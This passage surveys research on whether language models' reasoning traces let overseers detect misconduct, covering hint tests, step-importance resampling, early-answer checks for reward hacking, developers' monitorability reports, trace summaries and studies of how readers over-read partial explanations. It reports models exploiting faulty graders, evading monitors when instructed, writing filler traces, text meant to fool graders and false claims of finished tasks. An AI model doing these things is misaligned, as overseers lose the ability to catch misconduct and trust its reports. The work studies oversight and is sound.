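Zaman and Srivastava count an indirect effect, in which a hint changes the answer by changing the trace, in the trace's favour, because it means that the model did not make up the reasoning afterwards. That is correct, but an indirect effect can be harder for an overseer to detect than a direct one. When a hint acts directly, the trace may argue for A while the model answers C, and a careful reader could notice the mismatch. If the hint has shaped the trace itself, the overseer reads a connected argument for C with no sign of why the model began to make it.

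### Whether the necessary material is there

A hint test covers one factor that the tester already knows about. Meek and colleagues, in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, use "verbosity" for a broader property, whether a trace lists every factor needed to solve the task. A long trace can omit a factor as easily as a short one. Suppose a language model checks loan applications against a policy with five conditions, and its trace discusses four. Even if everything in the trace is true and the decision is correct, a credit officer cannot tell whether the model checked the fifth condition.

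*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a closely related score called coverage, which measures whether a person with the user's expertise could follow the trace to the same answer without supplying any difficult step. A language model grades each trace from 0, for no relevant reasoning, to 4, for all of it. When the researchers deleted paragraphs or an important step from good traces, the grades fell, as they should.

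Five models from 2025 scored between 95% and 99% of the maximum on hard questions in science, mathematics and abstract puzzles. Some of the faults that lost marks were serious. The grader found that some of GPT-OSS 120B's answers had no support in the reasoning, and that some of DeepSeek-R1's traces lacked most of the necessary calculations.

Traces can score 95% or more on coverage even though most of them fail the hint test, because the two tests use nearly opposite cases. Emmons and colleagues graded only correct answers to questions hard enough that the model had to write out its reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava used much easier questions and kept only the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Coverage is also a form of sufficiency, so a trace that derives the hinted answer flawlessly gets full marks even if it never mentions the hint.

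A trace can also be informative about the answer without helping the overseer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove this by dividing up the information that a trace carries once the prompt is known:

information about the output = information about the property being checked + information about the rest of the output

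If the output is a program, the overseer may want to know whether it cheats by storing the answers to its tests. She might predict the program's structure, variable names and most of its lines from the trace and still not know whether it cheats. All the information would then be in the last term. Anwar and colleagues show that if the middle term is zero, even a perfect monitor gains nothing from reading the trace. If it is above zero, the trace can add at most √(2I) to a perfect monitor's accuracy, where *I* is the middle term.

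Real monitors fall short of perfect ones for two reasons. They may misread the trace and so predict the wrong output, or they may fail to detect the property they are monitoring for even when they predict the output correctly. Anwar and colleagues expect the second problem to dominate with current models, which have little ability to encode hidden meanings in ordinary text. If so, improving the monitor may help more than giving it a fuller trace.

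### Which steps mattered

A trace of a thousand steps may contain everything the overseer needs and still be of little use if she can't tell which steps to read. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a step by resampling. They cut the trace just before the step, have the model finish it 50 times from there, and count how often it reaches the answer it originally gave. They do the same from just after the step. The difference is the step's importance:

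importance = P(same answer, given the trace up to and including the step) − P(same answer, given the trace before it)

One trace for a geometry problem contains two sentences about a possible mistake. The first is about whether the problem was set up wrongly, and it has no effect on the chance of reaching the model's final answer. The second is about the coordinates of a single point. It leads the model to find a sign error, and the chance rises from about 52% to about 94%. The two sentences look much alike, and their wording doesn't show which one mattered.

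Fifty samples give only a rough estimate. When two such estimates are near 50%, their difference has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, as large as the smallest effect Du and colleagues wanted to detect. They therefore looked for lasting shifts across many neighbouring steps instead of testing each step alone. Using this method, they found that fewer than 2% of the steps mattered in a small model's answers to the main set of maths problems.

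They then gave the traces to other language models and asked them to rate how important each step was. Even the best of these judges scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the labels. Training helped, but mostly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. The table shows how many of the steps that the trained models ranked in the top 0.5% were important, on problems similar to those used in training.

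| Final answer | Picks that were important | Most that the noise allowed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | 61% |
| Correct | 8–16% | 72% |

Du and colleagues suggest that key steps may be easier to find in wrong answers because the key step is often the line that states the final answer, which is an obvious guess, or because blunders are easier to spot than insights. An overseer who has a model highlight the key steps of a correct solution will mostly read the wrong steps. User studies are needed to find out whether people can pick out the right ones.

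The measure also has limits. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and from models far smaller than commercial ones. Resampling gives a score of zero to any step that the model would easily have replaced. If a strong model can work out a logical expression from any starting point, every step scores zero, even the steps that the answer logically requires. The same problem arose with the contract that states its warranty twice.

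Du and colleagues also combined resampling with a hint. They gave a small model 100 stories whose authors most readers had judged to be in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting the opposite. Agreement with the cue rose from 37% to 95%, while the share of traces with at least one important step fell from 58% to 15%. So in most traces produced with the cue, no step made a lasting difference to the answer, including any step that mentioned the cue. This means a model can pass the hint test even when its trace hardly affected its answer.

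### Forcing an early answer

A cheaper test is to cut the trace short and make the model answer at once. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut each trace at every tenth of its length and recorded the probability of each answer. They tested five open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Questions | Right by guessing | Right with no trace | Right with the full trace |
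|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 25% | 31–42% | 49–73% |
| MMLU-Pro (up to ten options) | about 10% | 40–50% | 61–79% |

Accuracy rose most steeply over the last 40% of the trace, so these models were not simply justifying answers they had already fixed. The benefit also depended on the content of the trace, not just its length. When Ballon and colleagues replaced the trace with random tokens of the same length, accuracy stayed near its starting level. A trace from a different question raised accuracy slightly at best and lowered it by 18 percentage points at worst. Shuffling the real trace still raised accuracy by up to 11 points, compared with 18 to 33 for the original.

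The column for answers with no trace matters just as much to an overseer. The models answered 40–50% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly without a trace, so for many questions the trace may contain little of what determined the answer. Du and colleagues found something similar by resampling. In 61% of their smallest model's responses in thinking mode, the chance of a correct answer was above 50% before the first step and stayed above 50% throughout.

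Early answers can expose a factor that researchers did not plant. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2026) look for models that earn high marks in training by exploiting a loophole, such as a faulty grader, while writing traces that look like honest work. Exploiting the loophole takes less effort than solving the problem, so these models can produce a high-scoring answer after only a small part of the trace. Their method, TRACE, cuts each trace at several lengths, estimates the reward for answering at each cut, and measures the area under the resulting curve. A large area suggests that the model is exploiting a loophole. TRACE outperformed the strongest monitor that read the traces by more than 65% in mathematics and more than 30% in coding.

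An early answer may just mean that the question was easy, so an overseer needs to compare the curve with those for problems of similar difficulty. An early answer also doesn't identify the shortcut. But for an overseer with thousands of traces to check, a list of cases in which the model seems to have reached the answer too soon is a good place to start.

### What developers report about current models

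Developers mostly test whether a trace is useful for monitoring, which is a more practical question than whether it is faithful. *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that a trace need not match the model's inner process if an overseer can use it to identify the behaviour she cares about. In the paper's tests, a monitor reads the trace and works out, for example, whether a hint changed the answer or whether the code cheats. The paper found that monitors did better with traces than with actions alone, and that longer traces were usually easier to monitor.

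OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, uses these tests and reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Most of the decrease comes from shorter traces that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and it mostly disappears among longer traces. Astra also leaves the trace empty or nearly empty more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

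It does not close everywhere. On a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers while its traces contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". The hint test finds the same failure in small models. Oddly, Astra acknowledged the change in its final answers to those questions more often than Sol did, so an overseer should read the answer as well as the trace. Monitors did better with Astra than with Sol when they saw only actions and outputs, but generally did worse when they saw everything.

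The UK's AI Security Institute tested how much mathematics Astra can do without writing a reasoning trace. It estimated that Astra can solve, half the time, competition problems that take about 31 minutes of work, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. If the estimate is roughly right, far more of Astra's reasoning appears in the trace only out of habit, and Korbak and colleagues' warning about harmless-looking traces applies to many more tasks. The institute could generally understand the traces Astra did write, but found them more compressed than Sol's, with more phrases of unclear meaning.

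OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to. It released the model anyway because it judged Astra more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. That may well be true, but less informative traces make it harder to check.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what the three leading American developers had published by mid-October 2026. Anthropic has raised concerns similar to OpenAI's, particularly about its most powerful Mythos-class models. Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models. Google DeepMind describes monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", but says the traces are still legible and informative.

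| Developer | Reported change in monitorability | Tests of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Substantial decrease for GPT-6 Astra | Some, including hint-style tests |
| Anthropic | Similar concerns about Mythos-class models | Some, by a different method |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models | Not systematic in its safety reports |

All three describe a decline or a growing difficulty, but Davies and Bearman note that the developers use different tasks, conditions and measures, so nobody can use these reports to rank the models. Outsiders can seldom repeat the tests, which require the original traces. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's traces on two of its three days with the model and had no access to Sol's.

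## What is lost when reasoning is summarised or shortened

Many overseers cannot read the reasoning trace. If the agent that deleted the backups runs on a commercial model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the administrator's company pays for the whole trace and receives a summary at most. Other traces are short from the start because the developer trained the model to write less. When something goes wrong, a provider can check the full trace behind a summary, but not reasoning that the model never wrote down.

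### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show

According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting gives developers the raw reasoning trace of a current Claude model. They can get a summary written by a different model. On newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the reasoning field is empty unless the developer asks for the summary. The main benefit of leaving it empty is that the answer starts to appear sooner.

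OpenAI still withholds its models' traces too. According to the June 2026 version of its guide, developers may need to have their organisation verified before they can get summaries. Google outputs only summaries of Gemini's reasoning, and only when the developer switches them on. The developer of an app built on one of these models decides how much of this, if any, the app's users see.

All three companies charge for the full trace. OpenAI and Google also report how many reasoning tokens the model used, so an overseer can calculate how much a summary shortens the trace. If the administrator's four-line summary is 60 tokens and the agent used 12,000, the summary is 0.5% as long as the trace. She can't tell from that figure what is missing, but it is easy to include beside the summary.

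Sometimes a model provides no summary at all. OpenAI confirmed in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on its developer forum, that its o3 model could omit the summary, particularly when the developer had given the model tools. Agents work by using tools, so omissions were more likely in the work for which an administrator would most want a summary. OpenAI had already improved the process for its GPT-5 models and planned to do the same for o3. Google's *Gemini の思考*, a guide in Japanese, tells developers to write code that handles an empty or missing summary.

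OpenAI has shown summaries in place of reasoning traces since it released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking and that the Claude 4 models returned a summary. A commenter in the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* quotes Anthropic's estimate that only around 5% of Claude 4's thought processes were long enough to need summarising. Later documents omitted the estimate, and regular users of these models in the thread disagreed about whether they were reading raw reasoning or a summary. Another commenter recalls when anyone could read the raw traces of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

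### Why providers hold back the trace

Competitors could train their own models on published reasoning traces, a practice called distillation. Traces are more useful for this than answers alone, because a model learns more from a worked solution. Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for summarising, which is broad enough to include copying. Several of its newer models may also refuse requests to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. These refusals are labelled "reasoning extraction", which suggests that copying is at least part of the concern.

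Traces can also contain material that a developer would never allow in an answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the trace as "a private space" in which training does not penalise the model's reasoning. A model might work through the details of a dangerous procedure in its trace and then decline to give them to the user, but anyone who could read the trace would still have them.

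A third argument is that publishing traces would make them less accurate. Customers would complain about rude, confused or alarming passages, and the developer would be tempted to train the model to write nicer ones. The model might then keep doing whatever drew complaints but stop writing it down.

Some evidence for this comes from deliberate attempts to spoil traces. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI's researchers rewarded one model for writing traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitors became much worse at overseeing it, mainly because its traces became far shorter. Monitoring kept getting harder after the length had settled, and some traces came to consist of a single filler word such as "Weasel". A second model lost reward for mentioning three topics, including cheating on tests. It stayed about as easy to monitor overall, with a small decline on coding tasks that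 invited cheating. The danger is real, but its size is uncertain because a developer who only polishes traces would apply less pressure than the first experiment did.

All three arguments are much stronger against publication than against showing traces to a few qualified outsiders under agreed rules. An auditor bound by confidentiality is unlikely to train a rival model or pass on dangerous instructions, and she isn't a customer who might complain. Traces could still leak, and a critical public report could also tempt a developer to tidy them.

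The case for giving outsiders access to models' full reasoning is that they currently can't check developers' claims. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that OpenAI's models tended to be easier to monitor than other companies' models. But it had to leave out the Claude 4 models and Gemini 2.5 and 3, because their developers share only summaries of the reasoning. That left the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and Kimi K2 Thinking for comparison. The paper also used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may be better at reading the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

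Companies wouldn't necessarily have to collect anything new for an auditor to see the full reasoning. Anthropic sends the customer an encrypted copy of the full text with each piece of reasoning, and the customer's software passes it back unchanged so that the model can continue its work. A company that kept these copies would already have the full reasoning behind a disputed decision, though it couldn't read it. In principle, Anthropic could decrypt only that reasoning for an auditor, without showing anything to anyone else.

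### A wrong remainder

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) compares what an overseer can learn about one wrong answer from a full trace, a summary and the answer alone. A model had to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. It answered 27, but the correct remainder is 3.

The quick way to solve this is to replace each number with its remainder. Since 33 × 31 = 1,023, the four remainders are 1, 24, 27 and 30. Their product is 19,440, which is 33 × 589 + 3.

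In the full trace, the third step gives the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29, but the correct remainder is 1. The trace contains three more wrong remainders and uses them in later products, so correcting the first wouldn't repair the calculation. If the first had been the only mistake, the model would have got 29 × 3 = 87, which leaves a remainder of 21. An overseer who knows this can tell that something else went wrong and can look for it in the steps.

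The summary, which Yu and colleagues invented for the comparison, mentions modular arithmetic and a remainder of 27 but contains no step that an overseer could check. She can still do the short calculation above, which gives 3 whichever version she has.

| What the overseer has | Can she discover that 27 is wrong? | Can she find the false steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Yes, by recalculating | Yes |
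| Summary | Yes, by recalculating | No |
| Answer alone | Yes, by recalculating | No |

An overseer can check an answer with just the question and an independent way of working it out, but finding the cause of an error requires a record of what the model did. If a bank independently checks every figure before it goes to a customer, it can stop the 27 from going out without seeing any of the model's reasoning. An engineer repairing the system needs the record to find out whether the model misread the question or made an arithmetic mistake. She also needs to know whether an agent saved one of the wrong remainders and used it elsewhere, because correcting the final answer wouldn't correct those other results.

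Having the trace is not enough, because the answer 27 agrees with the faulty steps before it, and an overseer who checks only whether the argument is internally consistent would approve it.

Another case from Yu and colleagues involves a puzzle that asks which of three clues are needed to identify a number. In its trace, the model correctly works out that two different pairs of clues each give 43, but it then chooses an option that contradicts this. Someone reading the trace could spot the contradiction without solving the puzzle, while someone told only that the model had compared the clues and chosen option C would have to solve it to find the mistake.

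Many decisions can't be checked by an independent calculation. The administrator can't compute how many backups her agent should have kept. She can see that it deleted them, but whether it had good reason to depends on what it read and how it weighed that, so the trace and the log of its actions are her main evidence. An overseer therefore loses least from a summary when she can verify the result in some other way, and most when the quality of the decision depends on how the model reached it.

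Even with a full trace, people don't always agree about where the reasoning failed. Two members of a laboratory independently marked up 48 traces for Yu and colleagues, and in 41 they agreed on where the first error was or that there was none. Yu and colleagues also record each check as failed, passed or unknown. An overseer who works from summaries should do the same. When a summary leaves out the steps, she can't check them and should enter "unknown". A form that offers only "pass" and "fail" will make her more likely to enter "pass".

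### What a summariser drops

A comparison published in August 2026 found that summaries were about a fifth as long as the underlying reasoning, and that a few left out a hedge, a cue that the answer came first, or all the mathematics.

Dropping a hedge from a summary can matter as much as dropping a step. Suppose the agent writes in its trace, "The instruction to keep these is probably out of date, though I can't confirm that." A summary might shorten this to "The agent found that the retention instruction was out of date." The administrator would learn that the instruction existed, which she couldn't have learned from the four-line summary, but she would have no reason to look into it.

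According to Anthropic, summarising preserves the key ideas of the model's thinking. That may well be true of most summaries, but the summarising model usually isn't told what the overseer is looking for, so it may treat a text file containing an instruction as a minor detail.

Choosing what to include is harder when the summary is written while the model is still reasoning, as Anthropic's summaries and Google's rolling summaries can be. The summariser then has to condense the early steps before the outcome is known. When the agent reads the text file, it hasn't deleted anything yet, so the instruction may look like one of many minor details. If nobody needs the summary immediately, an overseer would do better with one written after the task is finished, by a model that is given the outcome and told what she wants to check.

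Google advises developers who get an unexpected answer to study the summary carefully, since it can show how Gemini broke down the task and reached its conclusion. This is reasonable advice for catching a misunderstood question, but it wouldn't have helped with the wrong remainder, where the model understood the question and chose a suitable method.

A reader can also mistake a summary for the trace itself. In the example in OpenAI's June guide, the question is "What is the capital of France?" The summary spends several first-person sentences on keeping the reply brief while perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm, and nothing in its style shows that a summariser wrote it.

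### Training a model to write less

Reasoning tokens cost money and take time, so developers have an incentive to train models to use fewer. One way is a length penalty, which gives a model less reward for a long response than for a short one that is equally correct. Unlike summarising, a length penalty can change the reasoning itself. A model trained to be brief may leave out a step that it still carries out internally, or it may stop carrying out the step, for example by checking a document paragraph by paragraph instead of word by word. The overseer gets a shorter trace in both cases, but in the second she is also overseeing a less careful process.

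Shorter traces will usually mention any given factor less often because they contain fewer sentences. To find out whether training specifically removed mentions of a particular factor, a researcher needs to know how many would have disappeared by chance. One way to estimate this is to delete sentences at random from the original model's long traces until they are as short as the new ones, then count how many traces still mention the factor.

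Suppose the original traces have 40 sentences and the new ones have 10. The chance that at least one mention survives random deletion depends on how many there were to begin with:

| Sentences that mention the factor | Chance that at least one is among the 10 kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 85% |

If the original traces each mentioned the factor three times and 59% of the new ones mention it, training did no more damage than random cutting would have. If 90% do, the model has learned to keep what matters and drop the padding. If only 20% do, training has removed this factor more than others, which should worry an overseer even if the model's answers are as accurate as before.

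Experiments on small open models have given conflicting results. In some, length penalties made models less likely to acknowledge a hint that had changed their answers. In others, they made models more likely to do so, and part of the improvement remained when the researchers compared traces of equal length. Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers define an acknowledgement. If the hint is a professor's opinion, for example, a trace may mention the opinion but claim to set it aside. Some researchers would count this as acknowledging the hint, while others would count it as denying the hint's influence. An overseer deciding whether the answer rests on the professor's opinion needs the stricter definition, under which the trace must admit that the opinion influenced the answer.

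For larger models, the evidence is mostly about length. *Monitoring Monitorability* followed two large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The models became easier to monitor early in training and then stayed roughly level, apart from a dip in the middle of the Codex run. These changes largely tracked how much the models wrote. The paper concluded that training of this kind did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale of late 2025, but cautioned that two runs are a small sample. That caution was justified, because monitorability later declined with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI attributes most of that decline to shorter traces.

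A company that uses these models has some control over the length of the reasoning trace, because most models have a setting for reasoning effort, and a higher setting usually produces a longer trace. OpenAI also found that a smaller model reasoning at length could roughly match a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model needed more computation and was slightly less capable, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". But a customer who receives only summaries gets little direct benefit from accepting this tradeoff, because the provider keeps the longer trace.

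### Reading only the answer

An overseer who sees neither the trace nor a summary still has the model's final answer, which often includes an explanation. *Lie to Me* compared traces with final answers in cases where 12 open models had changed their answers to follow a hint. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the answers, so in more than half of the cases it found the hint only in the trace.

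Both figures overstate how often the models acknowledge the hint's influence, because a keyword search also counts traces that merely repeat the professor's opinion from the question. The same study used a stricter test, in which language models judged whether the trace acknowledged that influence. Rates on this test ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, so the keyword search's average of 87.5% for traces is almost as high as the best model's score. The gap between traces and answers is probably large however acknowledgement is counted.

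Models may leave the hint out of their answers for the same reason they leave out most of the arithmetic. People write answers to be shorter than their working, and models learn to do the same. The study suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it, but that is a lot to infer from an omission. The overseer is equally uninformed either way, but the remedy differs. If the answer is just brief, asking for a fuller one should help.

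OpenAI researchers similarly asked a model a further question after it had answered, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. Monitors that read the model's new reasoning did better than before, especially when the model had originally reasoned little. Monitors that read only its new answer improved less. Asking therefore helps, but the model still includes more in its reasoning than in its answer. These results are preliminary because the researchers tried only a few questions.

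Developers who can't get a model's reasoning trace sometimes tell the model to write out its reasoning in its answer. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, a 2026 conference paper, tested six models and concluded that such reasoning is not a drop-in substitute for the thinking that comes before an answer.

### What a monitor can do with each view

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI's researchers measured the value of the trace directly by giving monitors, usually GPT-5 Thinking, different views of the same runs. Some of the tasks were hint tests. Others were mathematics and physics problems that can be solved only by a few known routes, and the monitor had to find one of those routes in the model's work. A third group included impossible tasks, such as writing a program that runs faster than any program could. If the model's program passed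 the tests anyway, the researchers knew it had cheated.

They scored each monitor with

score = share of true cases flagged × share of other cases cleared

A monitor that flags 80% of the cheats and clears 95% of the honest runs scores 0.76 (0.80 × 0.95). Tossing a coin scores 0.25. Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If one run in a hundred involves cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time but scores zero on this measure.

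| View | What the monitor reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Tool calls, their results and the final answer | Middling |
| Trace only | The reasoning trace | Much better |
| Everything | All of the above | Generally best |

The middle row is surprising because a monitor that saw only the trace did much better than one that saw only the actions, even though it never saw the program that cheats or the command that deletes a file. When the monitor spent longer reasoning about each case, its score also rose faster if it could read the trace than if it had only the actions.

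The advantage did not hold for every model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces were the least useful to monitors of any model tested, while its actions were relatively revealing. In one set of tasks, where its tools were broken or essential information was missing, the model sometimes claimed to have finished anyway. Some of these lies left no sign in the trace, probably because such simple lies require no reasoning.

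Seeing more can occasionally mislead a monitor. While monitoring its own training runs, OpenAI found a few cases in which text in a model's final response fooled the monitor. The model had apparently written that text to impress the system grading it. A second monitor that reads only the trace would not see the text, which is a reason to run both monitors.

The scores on the hint tests are also somewhat lenient, because nobody can tell which individual answers a hint changed. *Monitoring Monitorability* gives the example of a model that guesses among four options, so it picks the hinted one 25% of the time without the hint. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks that option 85% of the time. Researchers can observe only the rise of 60 percentage points, so a monitor needs to flag only 60 of every 85 answers that match the hint to get full marks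 for detection. The hint actually produced 80 of those 85, so the monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get full marks.

The comparison dates from December 2025. Judging by OpenAI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra, the trace probably adds less for that model than for the models in the original experiment. It would be a mistake to assume that the trace helps every new model equally.

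OpenAI's comparison also had no monitor that read summaries, although a summary is what most of its customers can get. It therefore doesn't show whether a summary is worth nearly as much as the trace or hardly more than the actions. A developer with access to both could find out by adding one more view, the actions plus the summary, and calculating

share of the benefit kept = (score with summary − score with actions only) / (score with everything − score with actions only)

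Suppose monitors score 0.40 with the actions only, 0.80 with the actions and the full trace, and 0.50 with the actions and the summary. The summary then keeps a quarter of the trace's benefit. The developer should calculate this separately for each kind of misconduct, because a summariser that reliably reports cheating on tests might still leave out an instruction to keep the backups.

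## Whether readers take a partial account for the whole

The harm a partial account does depends on whether its reader takes it for the whole. An administrator may open the log before approving anything if she reads the four lines about the deleted backups as an extract, but not if she takes them for the whole story. Researchers have spent well over a decade studying how people read explanations, but they have seldom deliberately hidden part of an account to see whether readers' verdicts changed. Most of the evidence on truncation is therefore indirect.

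### Judging whether an explanation is complete

Kulesza and colleagues varied the completeness of explanations separately from their soundness in their experiment with a music recommender. Their 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight songs that the system had picked for them and read paper explanations of each choice. After every song, a researcher asked them why they thought the system had recommended it. The recommender took artists from people with similar taste, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists. In the most complete versions, participants saw all 15 of the similar listeners and a diagram of the whole process. In the least complete version, they saw five listeners and no diagram. To make an explanation less sound, the researchers described a much simpler model in place of the 100 trees.

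People who got the fullest and most accurate explanations had three of the four best scores for understanding the system. The group with accurate but incomplete explanations, which is what a good top-k list provides, had some of the worst scores. Each group had only four or five people, so this is weak evidence. The complete explanations also added new kinds of information, and the diagram may have helped more than the extra listeners did.

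Every participant, in every version, got a full list of the facts about a song that the recommender could use. Yet each one assumed at some point that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. They treated a complete list as partial, which is the opposite of taking a part for the whole.

Participants also rated how well the explanations covered everything important, on a scale from 0 to 21. The average rating was 13 overall and 18 in the group that saw the fullest and most accurate version. Participants who saw complete but oversimplified explanations wrongly rated them as incomplete. On average, a participant's ratings for accuracy and completeness differed by only 1.5 points, so these readers seem to have formed one general impression of quality. A designer who asks users whether anything is missing may therefore learn only whether they like the explanation.

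### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how things work much better than they do. People who feel sure they know how a crossbow works, or what causes the tides, usually rate their knowledge lower once they have to explain it. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists several likely causes, one of which is that people who can name the main parts of a system often assume they understand the whole, even if they know little about what happens inside those parts. An applicant whose refusal letter gives three reasons can name three parts of the decision, and may likewise assume that she understands all of it.

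To find out whether SHAP values produce the same illusion, Chromik's team asked people to play a private lender on a crowd-lending site. Forty took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online without one. A table showed 16 loan requests at a time, with a predicted risk of default for each and shading for how far each of seven facts had raised or lowered it. After exploring the table, participants wrote down how they thought the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and then saw their results. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage:

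| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had just after exploring the explanations. The lower ratings were justified, since the groups averaged 2.85 and 2.66 correct answers out of eight, respectively, and guessing would have averaged 1.86.

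The explanations caused only a little of this overconfidence. The online group rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanation, and a 4 on this scale meant they believed they knew the features' relative importance. SHAP values added about 0.4. The online ratings dropped sharply only after people learned that they had got most of the questions wrong, which would lower almost anyone's rating.

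The experiment also provides little evidence about truncation, because the table hid only effects smaller than one percentage point. Participants made mistakes mainly by generalising from the loans they had looked at, when the effect of one fact depended on the others. Some who thought aloud made up rules from a few features, for example that self-employed people in rural areas were a high risk, and missed that another feature mattered too. This problem matters more to a manager who wants to predict next year's decisions from a few explained cases than to a credit officer hearing one appeal.

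### Reading in what an explanation leaves out

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested directly whether people read too much into explanations. Their 200 participants lived in the UK, and 79% of them had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each saw four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index:

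- a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall
- a plot of how one person's prediction would change if two of the measurements changed
- a counterfactual, which is a sentence giving a small change that would reverse the prediction
- the model itself, printed as an equation or a decision tree

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled one of the statements and gave no basis for judging the other.

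| Explanation | Correct about what it stated | Recognised what it left unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Plot of two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

(The three approximate figures are calculations from the regression that Xuan and colleagues report.)

The plot is the closest of the four to a truncated explanation. The researchers picked its two measurements at random from the seven the model used, told participants that the others stayed constant, and asked whether these two were the most influential. Participants could not tell from the plot, but about three quarters of them answered "true" or "false". Xuan and colleagues report that people tended to take the measurements shown for the most important ones. A credit officer who sees three factors may likewise assume they are the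 top three, even if the lender chose them because they were the easiest to defend.

Some participants may have been reluctant to answer "cannot infer" because people expect test questions to have answers. By the same calculation, they chose it about 28% of the time when it was right and 19% when it was wrong, so they distinguished only slightly between the two kinds of statement. An officer reading a letter does not have to choose between three answers, and she may be more cautious.

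Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the ones they over-read most. The table fits this, but it has only four rows, and only the counterfactual differed reliably from the printed model in how often people over-read it. Most readers also drew unsupported conclusions from the printed model, even though it gave them a full account.

People who wrongly gave a definite answer were also more confident than those who recognised that they could not tell. The difference was statistically significant for the bar chart and the printed model. An overseer who feels sure of what a short explanation means may therefore be more likely to have read too much into it than one who feels unsure.

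Someone who wants to hide a factor can take advantage of this. Xuan and colleagues note that Lakkaraju and Bastani built explanations that disguised a model's unfairness and tested whether readers would believe the model was fair. Their model for bail decisions used race and gender, but the misleading explanations left both out and cited facts correlated with them. Readers with legal training were far more willing to trust the model after seeing these explanations. That is strong evidence that an omission can change readers' judgment of a model, because many of them would have rejected one they knew relied on race. But the researchers chose their omissions and substitutions to deceive, and an honest list of the three largest factors might rarely have such an effect.

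### Conflicting results on showing more

If people over-read short accounts, longer ones might seem the obvious answer. The experiments disagree about whether they help.

Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) studied a system that suggests diagnoses to health professionals. Fuller explanations made the professionals trust the system more but led them to rely on it too much. With less detailed explanations, they doubted the system and relied too much on their own judgement.

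In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, and its formula was either visible or hidden. People were best at predicting the model's estimates when it used two facts and they could see the formula. But they did not follow its advice more closely when doing so would have helped them, and people who saw a formula were worse at noticing when the model had badly mispriced an unusual flat.

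Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) compared real feature attributions with a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no useful information about the model. The real attributions improved people's decisions only marginally, and in some cases made those decisions worse.

| Study | What people got more of | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | The recommender's process and evidence | Understanding of the system | Better |
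| Bussone and colleagues | Facts behind a diagnosis | Trust and reliance | More trust, some of it misplaced |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | The model's formula | Noticing large mistakes | Worse |
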